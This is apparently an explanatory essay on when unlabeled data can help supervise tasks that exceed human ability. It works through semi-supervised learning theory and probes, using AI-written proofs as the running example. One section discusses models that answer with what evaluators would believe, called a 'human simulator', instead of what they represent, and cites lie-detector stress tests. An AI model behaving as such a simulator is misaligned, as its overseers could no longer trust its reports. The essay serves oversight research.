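# When unlabeled data helps supervise superhuman tasks: insights from semi-supervised learning theory

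## Superhuman tasks and what unlabeled data can mean for them

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a sample of cases with known answers, called labels, and a usually much larger sample without them. It was originally a way to save money, since photographs are free to collect but paying someone to label each one is slow and expensive. The field has a second use with language models, because on some tasks nobody can supply the labels at any reasonable price. A task counts as superhuman when a model does it better than the people who would have to check its answers. The open question is how far unlabeled cases can substitute for the missing labels.

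Suppose a research group has 10,000 candidate proofs written by AI systems and a model that can judge whether each one is valid. The group's mathematicians cannot judge them because the arguments are too long or too specialized. Nobody has translated the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If someone had, the computer could label them. Code review raises the same problem. A model inspects 10,000 changes to a program for subtle security flaws, its supervisors cannot confirm its verdicts, and often there is no formal specification of what the program should do.

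This is close to present practice. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) observe that AI systems can generate candidate solutions faster than experts can review them. Their checking system, OSVerify, found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints they gave it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. Fluent writing makes review harder. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, notes that an AI-assisted paper can read well and still contain a basic flaw that takes an expert a long time to find.

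Research since 2025 on eliciting answers that people cannot check has made the question pressing. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used labels that a model had generated for itself through Internal Coherence Maximization. On one task, guessing the gender of blog authors, human annotators scored about 60% and the model scored 80%, as high as it did with the true labels. The next year Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of techniques on datasets built to resemble real use more closely, and none did reliably well. Both groups could score their methods only because they had the true labels. Researchers have no such labels for a task beyond human ability, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could then fail without anyone noticing.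 Researchers must instead rely on arguments about when such a method ought to work, and semi-supervised learning theory has the most developed arguments of that kind.

### What the supervisors can supply

The group with the 10,000 proofs could be in any of four positions.

- It has no labels. Trying to get the model's best answers in this position, with no outside labels in training, is label-free elicitation.
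- It has weak labels on every case. A less able model, or a hurried student, marks all 10,000 proofs. Random slips matter less here than patterned ones: a marker who passes every well-written proof produces 10,000 labels that partly measure prose style. Training a strong model on such labels goes by the name of weak-to-strong generalization. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarizes earlier experience with it: the student can surpass its teacher but falls short of a student trained on true labels, a gap the paper then reports nearly closing.
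- It has correct labels on easy cases only. The mathematicians can check the 1,500 shortest proofs, say, and get them right. The gap in difficulty can be very wide. In the experiments of Canavan and colleagues, the easy task was comparing the sizes of numbers, and one of the hard ones was judging solutions to math word problems.
- It has a handful of costly correct labels, drawn from the whole range of difficulty. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) relies on labels like these. Two or three mathematicians refereed AI-written proofs of research problems, and the 16 proofs that the paper kept contained 24 errors, with only three proofs free of them. A group might buy 20 such reports. It will not buy 10,000.

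### Inputs, labels and error

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a list of numbers. The input, X, is the model's activations, meaning the list that one chosen layer produces at the end of the text. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, this list has 4,096 entries. The truth label, Y, is +1 if the proof is valid and −1 if it is not. A proof with an unnoticed gap has Y = −1 even if every referee has accepted it.

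A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from the activations. Most probes are linear. They multiply each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight, add up the results, and classify the proof as valid if the total exceeds some threshold. Some probes learn from contrast pairs, in which the same question appears twice with opposite answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses the question "Are cats mammals?", answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". The supervisor of proof 17 can also write such a pair, knowing that exactly one answer is true but not which one.

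A pseudolabel is a model-generated label used as a training target. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes a simple version in which the model answers an unlabeled question several times and the majority answer becomes the target. If the model labels proof 17 valid in 11 of 16 attempts, it is trained as though Y were +1.

Two distributions describe the collection. The input distribution, P(X), is how often each kind of input occurs. For example, 30% of the proofs might produce activations in some region. The labeling rule, P(Y|X), is the probability of each label given the input. For example, 90% of the proofs in that region might be valid.

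Excess risk is a classifier's error rate minus the lowest rate that any classifier could reach from the same inputs. If no classifier could err on fewer than 8% of the proofs and the group's probe errs on 12%, the excess risk is 4 percentage points. The minimax rate is how fast this excess shrinks as data grows, for the best available method on the least favorable distribution in some family. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2020), a survey of the theory, gives $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the standard rate with $n$ labels and no further assumptions, but it measures the excess against the best classifier in a fixed class rather than the best of all classifiers. At that rate, halving the excess takes four times as many labels.

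### What the unlabeled cases reveal

The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X).$$

An unlabeled proof is a draw from P(X) alone. With 10,000 of them the group can estimate P(X) fairly well, and with infinitely many it would know P(X) exactly. But a classifier has to learn P(Y|X), which the group can't observe directly from any number of unlabeled proofs. So their value depends on how much the group can infer about P(Y|X) from P(X).

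Pseudolabels do not solve this problem, because the model computes them from the inputs, so they add no information about truth beyond what the inputs and the model already contain. But the model may already contain a lot of it. The model learned to represent proofs from a huge amount of human text in which people assert, correct and refute things, so its activations may already sort proofs by something close to validity. Whether they do has to be tested, and the answer can differ between models.

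Suppose they do, and the activations fall into two groups, one of valid proofs and one of flawed proofs. Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, analyze the standard mathematical version. Each group is a round Gaussian cloud, the two are equally large, and their centers lie at β and −β, on opposite sides of the origin. Then

$$P(X) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{N}(\beta, I) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{N}(-\beta, I).$$

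Replacing β with −β leaves P(X) unchanged but flips the predicted label of every proof. Because of this sign ambiguity, unlimited unlabeled data would locate both centers but would not determine which one belongs to the valid proofs.

In one dimension, with the centers at +2 and −2, the best boundary is at zero, and unlabeled data is enough to find it. A classifier that splits the proofs there misclassifies 2.3% of them with the right orientation and 97.7% with the wrong one. One randomly chosen proof with a correct label gives the right orientation 97.7% of the time, and a majority vote among three gives it about 99.8% of the time, so a few expert reports are well worth paying for if a group can afford them.

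A group with no labels must get the missing bit elsewhere. Contrast pairs do not provide it, since swapping "true" and "false" in every pair still leaves one true member in each. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective does not determine which orientation is correct. In their evaluation they took whichever orientation scored higher on the test set, which uses one bit of label information. They also sketch a way to settle the orientation in principle from the logic of conjunctions. Outside knowledge about the labels can sometimes supply the bit too. Nie and colleagues point out that valid solutions are rare in hard discovery problems, so if one cloud were nine times the size of the other, the group could reasonably bet that the small one held the valid proofs.

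All of this assumes that the clouds separate valid work from flawed work. If the activations split by writing style instead, a few correct labels will attach the words "valid" and "flawed" to two groups that have little to do with validity.

### Truth, the model's belief and human belief

A labeling based on writing style is easy to distinguish from the truth, but two others are much harder because they agree with the truth most of the time.

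| Proof | Truth | Model's belief | Supervisors' belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short textbook argument, correct | valid | valid | valid |
| Polished argument with a gap only the model detects | flawed | flawed | valid |
| Argument with a gap that nobody detects | flawed | valid | valid |
| Correct argument by an unfamiliar method | valid | valid | flawed |

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as truthful if it matches the facts, and as honest if it is the answer that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. The paper calls a system that instead answers with whatever its evaluator would believe an "evaluation simulator". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses older terms for the same contrast, taken from Paul Christiano and colleagues (2021). A "direct translator" reports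 what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude.

The textbook argument gets the same label in every column, so a correct label on it cannot show which column a probe has learned. When a proof has a gap that nobody detects, even a perfect reading of the model's belief gives the wrong answer. Something similar happened with an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* recounts that after GPT-6 Pro repaired an early error, three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, and then OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system that is in a position to infer the answer, but in practice it is hard to know whether a model meets those conditions for a given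 batch of proofs.

Testing for belief also requires a working definition of it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the stance that its ordinary assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and checks this with five samples per question. The paper then discards the questions on which that stance is false. This suits the study of lying, but it means the model's belief is true on every remaining question, so we cannot tell from the results whether a detector tracks belief or truth.

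Human belief is easier to separate from truth, since history provides examples. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, collected claims that are false today but that a historical figure would have accepted, such as Darwin on the luminiferous aether. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to speak as these figures. The model readily took on the characters, but a truth probe's score for the outdated claims rose by only 0.05, on a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. This is decent evidence that a model's statements can change while its activations barely do, but weaker evidence about belief because, as Sturgeon and colleagues caution, the probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

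Methods that learn from unlabeled activations can easily pick out the wrong feature. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added to movie reviews a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice on whether each review was positive. The activations still separated positive reviews from negative ones, but they separated Alice's opinions more prominently, and the label-free methods found her opinions instead of the reviews' sentiment.

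### What it means for unlabeled data to help

"Unlabeled data helps" can be a claim about identification, meaning that only the true labeling fits P(X) and the method's assumptions. The two Gaussian clouds fall one bit short of this, because P(X) doesn't determine which cloud gets which label. A group with no labels needs identification or an outside hint that completes it. A group with weak labels on every case needs the same, because it needs some reason to prefer the true labeling to one that reproduces the marker's habits. Labels on easy proofs leave a similar choice open, between the truth about the hard proofs and what the supervisors would say about them.

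A more modest claim is that unlabeled data reduces the number of labels needed. If training a probe would take 500 expert reports from labels alone and 5 with the unlabeled proofs added, the proofs have cut the number of reports needed by a factor of 100, even though they identified nothing by themselves. This is the claim that matters to a group with only a few expensive labels, and it holds very well for the two clouds.

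Another claim is that using the unlabeled proofs never lowers a method's accuracy. A method can meet this standard by ignoring them, so the claim is of interest only alongside some gain. It is also hard to guarantee. Mey and Loog stress that unlabeled data can lower accuracy when a method's assumptions are false. They describe a 2018 result by Krijthe and Loog showing that, for a broad family of classifiers under mild conditions, there is always some labeling of the unlabeled cases on which the semi-supervised version does worse than the supervised one.

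Without labels, there is no supervised classifier to use as a baseline, so the natural comparison is with asking the model directly. Burns and colleagues found that their label-free probe scored 71.2% on average across five models, against 67.2% for direct questioning with balanced answers. On one of the five, RoBERTa, the probe was about two points worse.

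## Why unlabeled data cannot help without an assumption about labels

Unlabeled proofs reveal only P(X), so they can improve a classifier only if P(X) bears on the labels or on how much each mistake counts. If the group with the 10,000 proofs assumes no connection between P(X) and the labeling rule, unlabeled data cannot identify the true labeling. It then usually reduces the number of labels needed by a modest factor at best, and for several standard classifiers, no way of using it is guaranteed not to make the classifier worse.

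### Separate parameters

The oldest argument for this is Bayesian. Seeger (2002), in *Learning with labeled and unlabeled data*, is the usual reference for it, and Mey and Loog set out the details. Let μ stand for the parameters of the input distribution and θ for the parameters of the labeling rule. Suppose that, before seeing any data, the group's beliefs about the two are independent, so that learning μ would tell it nothing about θ. After $n$ labeled and $m$ unlabeled proofs, Bayes' rule gives

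$$p(\theta,\mu\mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \Big[p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\Big]\Big[p(\mu)\prod_{i=1}^{n+m}P(x_i\mid\mu)\Big].$$

The unlabeled proofs appear only in the second bracket, which doesn't contain θ, so they don't change the group's beliefs about the labeling rule.

For example, suppose experts have checked 8 proofs from one region of the activations and found 6 of them valid. If the group initially considered every validity rate equally likely, it now expects 70% of the proofs in that region to be valid. The group then finds 3,000 unlabeled proofs in the same region and learns that the region holds about 30% of its collection. It still expects 70% of the region's proofs to be valid, and it is exactly as unsure of that figure as before.

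The prior independence does all the work here, and the two Gaussian clouds violate it. There the same β fixes both the positions of the clouds and the labeling rule, which is

$$P(Y=+1\mid X=x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta\cdot x}}.$$

Every unlabeled proof sharpens the estimate of β, up to its sign, and so sharpens the labeling rule too. But a group can't obtain this benefit just by writing down a model with a shared parameter. The sharing has to be true of the proofs. (One proposal, the independent mechanisms principle, ties the answer to whether the inputs cause the labels or the reverse.)

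Mey and Loog point out a gap in this argument, as do Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* Unlabeled data can still be useful when it leaves beliefs about θ unchanged. A classifier's error rate is an average over P(X), so knowing how the proofs are distributed shows which mistakes would raise it most. The gains that remain without any link between P(X) and the labels come mostly from this knowledge.

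### Relabeling the same activations

A second argument does not depend on prior beliefs. If we change some of the labels in any labeling of the 10,000 proofs but leave the activations alone, the unlabeled set stays the same. So the unlabeled set fits all $2^{10{,}000}$ possible labelings equally well. The sign ambiguity of the two clouds is a mild case of this, with only one alternative labeling.

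The learner must then use labels to choose between labelings, and Göpfert and colleagues calculate how slowly more labels improve that choice. Suppose a quarter of the proofs fall in a disputed region where either 55% or 45% are valid, and P(X) is the same in both cases. Out of 100 randomly chosen labels, about 25 will land in the region. By their calculation, in at least one of the two cases, any method will pick the wrong version at least about 25% of the time, even if it knows P(X) exactly. Picking the wrong version lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

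More labels would make it possible to tell these two versions apart reliably, but other pairs would still be too close to distinguish. If the difference between the two versions shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of labels $n$ grows, the chance of picking the wrong one stays roughly constant. So as long as the possible labeling rules include such close pairs, the excess risk can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, with or without unlabeled data.

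### A learner that knows the input distribution exactly

*Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) studies a learner that knows P(X) exactly, which is the most that unlabeled data could provide. If this learner needs many labels, so does any learner with a finite unlabeled sample.

Their simplest case puts the inputs on a line. Suppose a probe gives each proof a single score, and the valid proofs are exactly those above some unknown cutoff. A histogram of the scores might show two humps with a gap between them, and it is tempting to put the cutoff in the gap. A device they call the rescaling trick shows why nothing yet justifies this:

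1. Replace each score by its percentile, the share of proofs that score lower. A learner that knows P(X) can do this exactly.
2. The percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the histogram looked like. The humps and the gap disappear.
3. The order of the proofs hasn't changed, so a cutoff on scores is still a cutoff on percentiles. Its error rate hasn't changed either, because that is just the share of proofs between the guessed cutoff and the true one.
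4. Any method that succeeds with $m$ labels on evenly spread inputs therefore succeeds with $m$ labels on the original scores. Converting percentiles back into scores gives the same result in the other direction.

The worst-case number of labels is therefore the same for every continuous distribution on the line. The true cutoff could be at the 73rd percentile, in the middle of a hump in the density, and P(X) would provide no evidence against it. The same argument applies to any class of classifiers that stays the same when the line is stretched, such as those that mark a few intervals as valid.

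Knowing P(X) still helps a little. Without it, the learner can put its cutoff at the lowest-scoring proof that an expert has labeled valid. The error reaches ε only if no labeled proof falls in the slice just above the true cutoff that contains a share ε of all proofs. With $m$ labels the probability of that is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

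$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A learner that knows P(X) can split the difference. If the lowest-scoring valid proof is at the 64th percentile and the highest-scoring flawed one is at the 56th, it puts the cutoff at the 60th. It is then off by at most 4 points, where the first rule could be off by 8. For this learner

$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln 2}{2\varepsilon}$$

labels are enough. To get an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, set ε = δ = 0.05. The first formula gives about 60 labels and the second about 37.

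Both numbers are upper bounds on how many labels are needed. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a lower bound of $(\ln(1/\delta)-\ln 2)/(2.01\,\varepsilon)$ for the learner that knows P(X), but only for ε below 0.001. At ε = 0.0005 and δ = 0.05, this lower bound is about 2,300 labels, while about 6,000 are sufficient without P(X). As δ shrinks, the ratio of the sufficient number to the lower bound approaches about two. If no cutoff separates valid from flawed proofs perfectly, the required number is of order $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ with or without P(X), so knowing P(X) again changes it by only a constant factor.

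### How general the limit is

Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that, for every class of classifiers, some supervised method needs at most a constant factor more labels than the best method that knows P(X), in the worst case over labelings. The constant could depend on the class but not on P(X).

Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, showed that this conjecture is partly right. They studied the case where some classifier in the class is perfect, and they allowed the supervised learner twice the error. For a finite class, the factor is then at most of order the logarithm of the number of classifiers, provided the class includes the two classifiers that give every input the same label. For an infinite class, the result depends on the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If $d$ is finite, the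 factor is at most of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If $d$ is infinite, the conjecture can fail completely. They constructed a class that a learner with enough unlabeled data can learn from finitely many labels, but for which no fixed number of labels guarantees that a supervised learner will do even slightly better than chance.

Their construction resembles a long checklist. Suppose a proof is valid exactly when one particular item is ticked, but nobody knows which item. The learner can use unlabeled proofs to find the items that are almost never ticked, and ignore them. If one of them were the right item, nearly every proof would be flawed, and answering "flawed" every time would be nearly correct. The learner needs labels only to choose among the few items that remain. This works without any link between P(X) and the labels, because the unlabeled proofs are used only to find which differences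 between classifiers matter.

The advantage of knowing P(X) can grow very slowly, though. In *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019) proved that it is a factor of order $\log n$ for a checklist of $n$ items. Suppose a checklist has a billion items, with one ticked on half the proofs and each of the others on 1%. Their lower bound then shows only that a learner who doesn't know P(X) needs more than one label. They also proved that knowing P(X) brings no advantage if the class contains every possible labeling, which agrees with the relabeling argument.

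Labeling only the 10,000 proofs the group already has is no easier in the worst case than learning to classify future proofs, as Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz (2016) proved in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification*. The number of labels needed is still at least of order $d/\varepsilon+\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$, as long as the labeled cases don't outnumber the unlabeled ones. They also proved that the worst-case expected error with $m$ labels is at least $(d-1)/(16m)$. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has $d$ = 4,097. So if experts labeled 5,000 of the proofs correctly, the worst-case expected error on the other 5,000 would be at least 5.1%, even if some linear probe classified all 10,000 perfectly.

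That worst case is an unusual collection of many copies of about 4,000 distinct inputs with unrelated labels, so knowing one input's label doesn't help predict the labels of the other distinct inputs. Real activations are probably much easier to learn from, but a group that wants to rely on this has to specify what makes them easier.

### When the learning rate can improve

The unlimited advantage that Darnstädt and colleagues found depends on letting the learner collect as many unlabeled cases as the particular P(X) requires. Göpfert and colleagues consider such comparisons unrealistic and set stricter terms. The set of possible distributions must be the same for both learners and can't change with the sample size. The semi-supervised learner gets a finite unlabeled sample, whose size may depend only on the number of labels. They then compare the two learners' minimax rates, so a constant-factor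 improvement doesn't count as help, however large.

On these terms, unlabeled data can never make an unlearnable problem learnable, because a supervised learner with $n+u$ labels can discard $u$ of them and imitate a semi-supervised learner with $n$ labeled and $u$ unlabeled cases. If the semi-supervised learner eventually succeeds, so does the supervised one.

Faster rates are possible, however, even with only two kinds of proof, A and B. Suppose the more common kind is mostly valid and the rarer kind mostly flawed. Someone who knew P(X) exactly could then write down the best classifier without any labels. But a finite unlabeled sample doesn't improve the worst-case rate, because the two kinds might make up 50.001% and 49.999% of the collection while their validity rates are far apart, and then no realistic sample would show which is more common.

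Göpfert and colleagues remove this obstacle by linking the two quantities. If 60% of the proofs are of kind A, then 60% of the A proofs and 40% of the B proofs are valid. When the two kinds are almost equally common, confusing them adds almost no error. With $n$ labeled proofs, a supervised learner's excess risk falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A learner that also has $u$ unlabeled proofs, and counts which kind is more common, has an excess risk of at most order $1/\sqrt{n+u}$. With 100 labels and 10,000 unlabeled proofs, the excess risk improves from roughly 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring constants. In general, $n^2$ unlabeled cases give a rate of $1/n$, and exponentially many in $n$ give an exponential rate.

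In this example the labels have become unnecessary, so it is a poor model of most real problems. Göpfert and colleagues therefore mix it half and half with an ordinary problem on which unlabeled data doesn't help. Unlabeled data improves the rate for the mixture from $1/\sqrt{n}$ to $1/n$, but no amount of it improves the rate further.

They call their examples artificial, and each one assumes a rule about how the label depends on which kind of example is more common. For difficult proofs the rule could easily be wrong. If valid solutions are rare, as Nie and colleagues expect for hard discovery problems, flawed proofs are probably more common. A learner that assumed valid proofs were more common would then label both kinds wrong, and more unlabeled proofs would only make it do so more consistently.

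### No guarantee against harm

Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning*, showed that for linear classifiers, whether a cautious method can rule out harm depends on how it is trained. Linear classifiers are usually trained to minimize a loss, a smooth substitute for the error rate that depends on the score given to each case. Krijthe and Loog call a semi-supervised method safe if its total loss on the labeled and unlabeled cases is no higher than the supervised classifier's for every possible labeling of the unlabeled cases.

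Suppose the loss never rises as the score moves toward the correct label, as in logistic regression, support vector machines and the exponential loss. If a semi-supervised method returns any classifier other than the supervised one, its loss on the labeled cases is higher, because the supervised classifier is the unique best fit to them. On each unlabeled case, the change in score fails to reduce the loss under at least one of the two possible labels. If every unlabeled case has such a label, the total loss is higher than the supervised classifier's. So the only way to guarantee doing no worse than the supervised classifier, whatever the true labels are, is to ignore the unlabeled data.

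The squared loss is an exception, because it also penalizes correct scores that overshoot their target. Suppose the target is +1 for a valid proof and −1 for a flawed one, and the supervised classifier gives an unlabeled proof a score of 3. The loss is 4 if the proof is valid and 16 if it is flawed. Lowering the score to 2 cuts these losses to 1 and 9, so the loss falls whichever label is correct. Krijthe and Loog prove that a guaranteed improvement in the loss exists whenever the supervised scores of all the unlabeled cases lie beyond ±1. This improvement need not correct any labels, since the classifier in this example calls the proof valid at either score, but Krijthe and Loog point to experiments in which accuracy also improved.

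Their result concerns the worst labeling, and a particular dataset may be far from that case. But unlabeled data can also lower accuracy on ordinary datasets. Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori (2026), in *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite*, trained small neural networks with and without pseudolabels. On a credit default dataset with 100 labels per class and 300 unlabeled cases, pseudolabels lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 70.4%. For classifying handwritten digits as 4s or 9s, with 30 labels per class and 5,000 unlabeled images, pseudolabels raised accuracy from 94.1% to 96.5%. Hirose and colleagues attribute the difference to the digits' well-separated clusters, which tabular data typically lacks. Clear clusters don't guarantee that unlabeled data will help, though. Ben-David and colleagues constructed cases where each cluster has a single label, but a boundary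 through the sparsest region is still less accurate than the best boundary.

### Gains that need no link to the labels

The reduction from 60 labels to 37 requires no connection between P(X) and the labeling rule, and neither does the gain from reweighting. If a region contains 30% of all proofs but only 20 of the 100 labeled ones, the group can count each of those 20 one and a half times. Mey and Loog describe a 2008 analysis by Sokolovska and colleagues in which this kind of correction makes the fitted model less variable when there are enough labels, but only if the model's form is wrong. If the form is right, ordinary fitting is already as precise as possible.

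A larger gain is available to a group that wants to estimate a quantity, such as the share of its proofs that are valid, without needing to know which ones. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Count a valid proof as 1 and a flawed one as 0, and let $f(X)$ be the model's own verdict. The group averages the verdicts over all $N$ proofs and then corrects that average using the $n$ proofs that experts have checked:

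$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big).$$

Suppose the model passes 60% of the 10,000 proofs. Experts check 100 chosen at random and find that the model wrongly passed 10 of them and wrongly failed none, so the corrected estimate is 60% minus 10%, or 50%.

The model's verdicts make the estimate more precise. With the 100 labels alone, the variance of a single label is 0.25 and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/100}=0.05$. With the verdicts, the standard error depends on the variance of the residual $Y-f(X)$ instead. If the model errs on 10% of proofs, always in the same direction, this variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the standard error falls to $\sqrt{0.09/100}=0.03$. (Averaging over 10,000 proofs instead of infinitely many adds less than 0.001 to the standard error.) The group would need about 278 labels to reach the same precision without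 the model.

This works even if the model's errors are systematic, because the correction measures them. But a poor model can still make the estimate less precise. If its verdicts were coin flips, the residual variance would rise to 0.5 and the standard error to about 0.07, unless the group gave the verdicts less weight.

The method needs correct labels drawn from the target task, and a larger $N$ cannot make up for their absence. If experts check only the shortest proofs, and the model makes no mistakes on those, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 60%. If hurried referees accept the same polished but flawed proofs that the model accepts, the method precisely estimates what referees would accept.

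The 2026 paper by Hirose and colleagues applies a related idea to training a classifier. If the group knows what share of its proofs is valid, it can compute the flawed proofs' contribution to the loss without labeled flawed proofs. It scores every unlabeled proof as though it were flawed, then subtracts the valid proofs' contribution. This estimate is correct on average, whether or not the activations form clusters. Hirose and colleagues derive the lowest-variance combination of this estimate and the ordinary one. They also extend the approach to more than two classes, which an earlier version by Sakai and colleagues (2017) could not handle.

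For true-or-false labels the advance is smaller. With two classes and plain error counting, the 2017 version was provably already the best of its kind. In one test with a smoother training loss and balanced classes, the new estimator cut the variance to 88.3% of the labels-only figure, which is equivalent to having about 13% more labels. The older estimator cut it to 95.3%. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 97.8% on detecting forged banknotes with 30 labels per class, but fell from 79.8% to 79.3% on the credit data with 100 per class.

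The method also requires correct labels from every class and known class proportions, and the experiments set aside at least 60 more cases for validation. A group with proofs that nobody can check doesn't know what share of them is valid. It could estimate that share with prediction-powered inference, but only if it had correct labels for a random sample of the same proofs.

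## The cluster assumption and boundaries through sparse regions

Larger reductions in the number of labels needed require a link between P(X) and the labeling rule. One common candidate is the cluster assumption, which says that inputs form clusters and that most inputs in a cluster share a label. If the group's activations form such clusters, the group can locate them using the 10,000 unlabeled proofs, and then needs only a few expert reports per cluster to label it.

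In Seeger's wording, two inputs should have the same label if some path between them stays in regions of relatively high density. Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, pointed out two gaps in this. Labels are partly random, so two proofs with nearly identical activations can still differ in validity, and "relatively high" has no fixed meaning. Rigollet's definition repairs both. Let p(x) be the density of inputs at x, and choose a level λ. The inputs with density at least λ,

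$$\Gamma(\lambda)=\{x : p(x)\ge\lambda\},$$

fall into connected pieces, and these pieces are the clusters. The cluster assumption holds at level λ if the most likely label is the same throughout each piece.

If the density is the height of the land and λ is sea level, the clusters are the islands. An island where 90% of the proofs are valid satisfies the assumption as long as no part of it is mostly flawed. Several islands can share a label. Lowering λ makes the islands grow and merge, so the assumption becomes stricter. The group has to choose λ itself, and Rigollet warns that choosing it from the data would require labels and give much worse guarantees.

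### Voting within a cluster

Suppose the group knows exactly where one cluster is, and experts check $k$ randomly chosen proofs from it. Count each valid proof as +1 and each flawed one as −1. If a share $q$ of the cluster is valid, with $q$ above one half, the expected average is $2q-1$. A majority vote fails only if the average is zero or less, which puts it at least $2q-1$ below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded quantities can stray, then gives

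$$P(\text{wrong vote})\le e^{-k(2q-1)^2/2}.$$

This bound falls exponentially with the number of labels. In a cluster where 90% of the proofs are valid, 11 labels bring the bound down to 3%, and the exact probability of a wrong vote is only about 0.03%. Mixed clusters need many more labels. If 60% of the proofs are valid, the bound takes 150 labels to fall to 5%, and the exact probability takes about 65.

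Rigollet's theorem covers all the clusters at once, with $n$ labels drawn from the whole collection. Write η(x) for the probability that a proof with activations x is valid, and for each cluster $T_j$ let

$$\delta_j=\int_{T_j}|2\eta(x)-1|\,p(x)\,dx.$$

This is how much the overall error rate rises if the vote in that cluster goes wrong. The excess risk inside the clusters is then at most

$$2\sum_j \delta_j\,e^{-n\delta_j^2/2}.$$

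If a cluster contains 40% of all proofs and 90% of the proofs in it are valid, then δ = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The cluster adds at most 0.4 percentage points of excess risk with 100 labels, and at most 0.002 percentage points with 200. At the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, doubling the labels would remove less than a third of the excess risk.

Excess risk may overstate how well this works for the group. The vote labels every proof in the cluster valid, including the 10% that are flawed. Excess risk leaves out those mistakes because they are unavoidable under the cluster assumption. But a group that mainly wants to catch polished, flawed proofs will catch none of them in a mostly valid cluster.

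Unlabeled proofs don't help outside the clusters. The cluster assumption doesn't constrain labels there, so the relabeling argument applies. The excess risk in those regions falls at ordinary supervised rates, which Rigollet puts between $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-1}$. If 20% of the proofs lie there, their errors soon outweigh those inside the clusters. Rigollet therefore measures excess risk only inside the clusters, and suggests that when labels are very scarce it may be better not to classify the other inputs. This could be a serious restriction for proofs, since one that uses an unfamiliar method may well have unusual activations and so fall outside the clusters.

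In practice the group must also find the clusters. Rigollet's procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate the density from the $m$ unlabeled inputs and keep the region where it clearly exceeds λ.
2. Remove thin fragments, and merge pieces that are closer together than $2/\log m$.
3. Label each remaining piece by majority vote.

If the true clusters have no thin necks and lie at least a fixed distance apart, this adds an error of order $m^{-a}$, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent $a$ depends on how accurately the group can estimate the density, and estimating the density is the main obstacle for activations.

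### The gap between clusters

Labeled proofs also show where the clusters are, so a supervised learner with enough of them can find the clusters without unlabeled proofs. Unlabeled proofs should therefore matter most when the clusters are too close together for the learner to separate using labeled proofs alone. *Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) shows when this happens.

In this model, the inputs come from a few components, each spread over its own connected region. The density within a component never falls below some minimum, so the total density jumps wherever a component begins or ends. The edges of the components divide the space into decision sets. Two components that don't overlap give two decision sets, while two that partly overlap give three, because the overlap is a set of its own. The assumption is that the quantity to be predicted varies smoothly within each decision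 set, though it may jump between them.

The margin γ is the smallest width of any decision set or of any gap between components. It is positive if the components are separate and negative if they overlap. Singh and colleagues compare ordinary learners with one that is given the exact decision sets. Finding the sets is useful only if this informed learner does better than a supervised one. In that case, unlabeled data helps to the extent that it reveals the sets.

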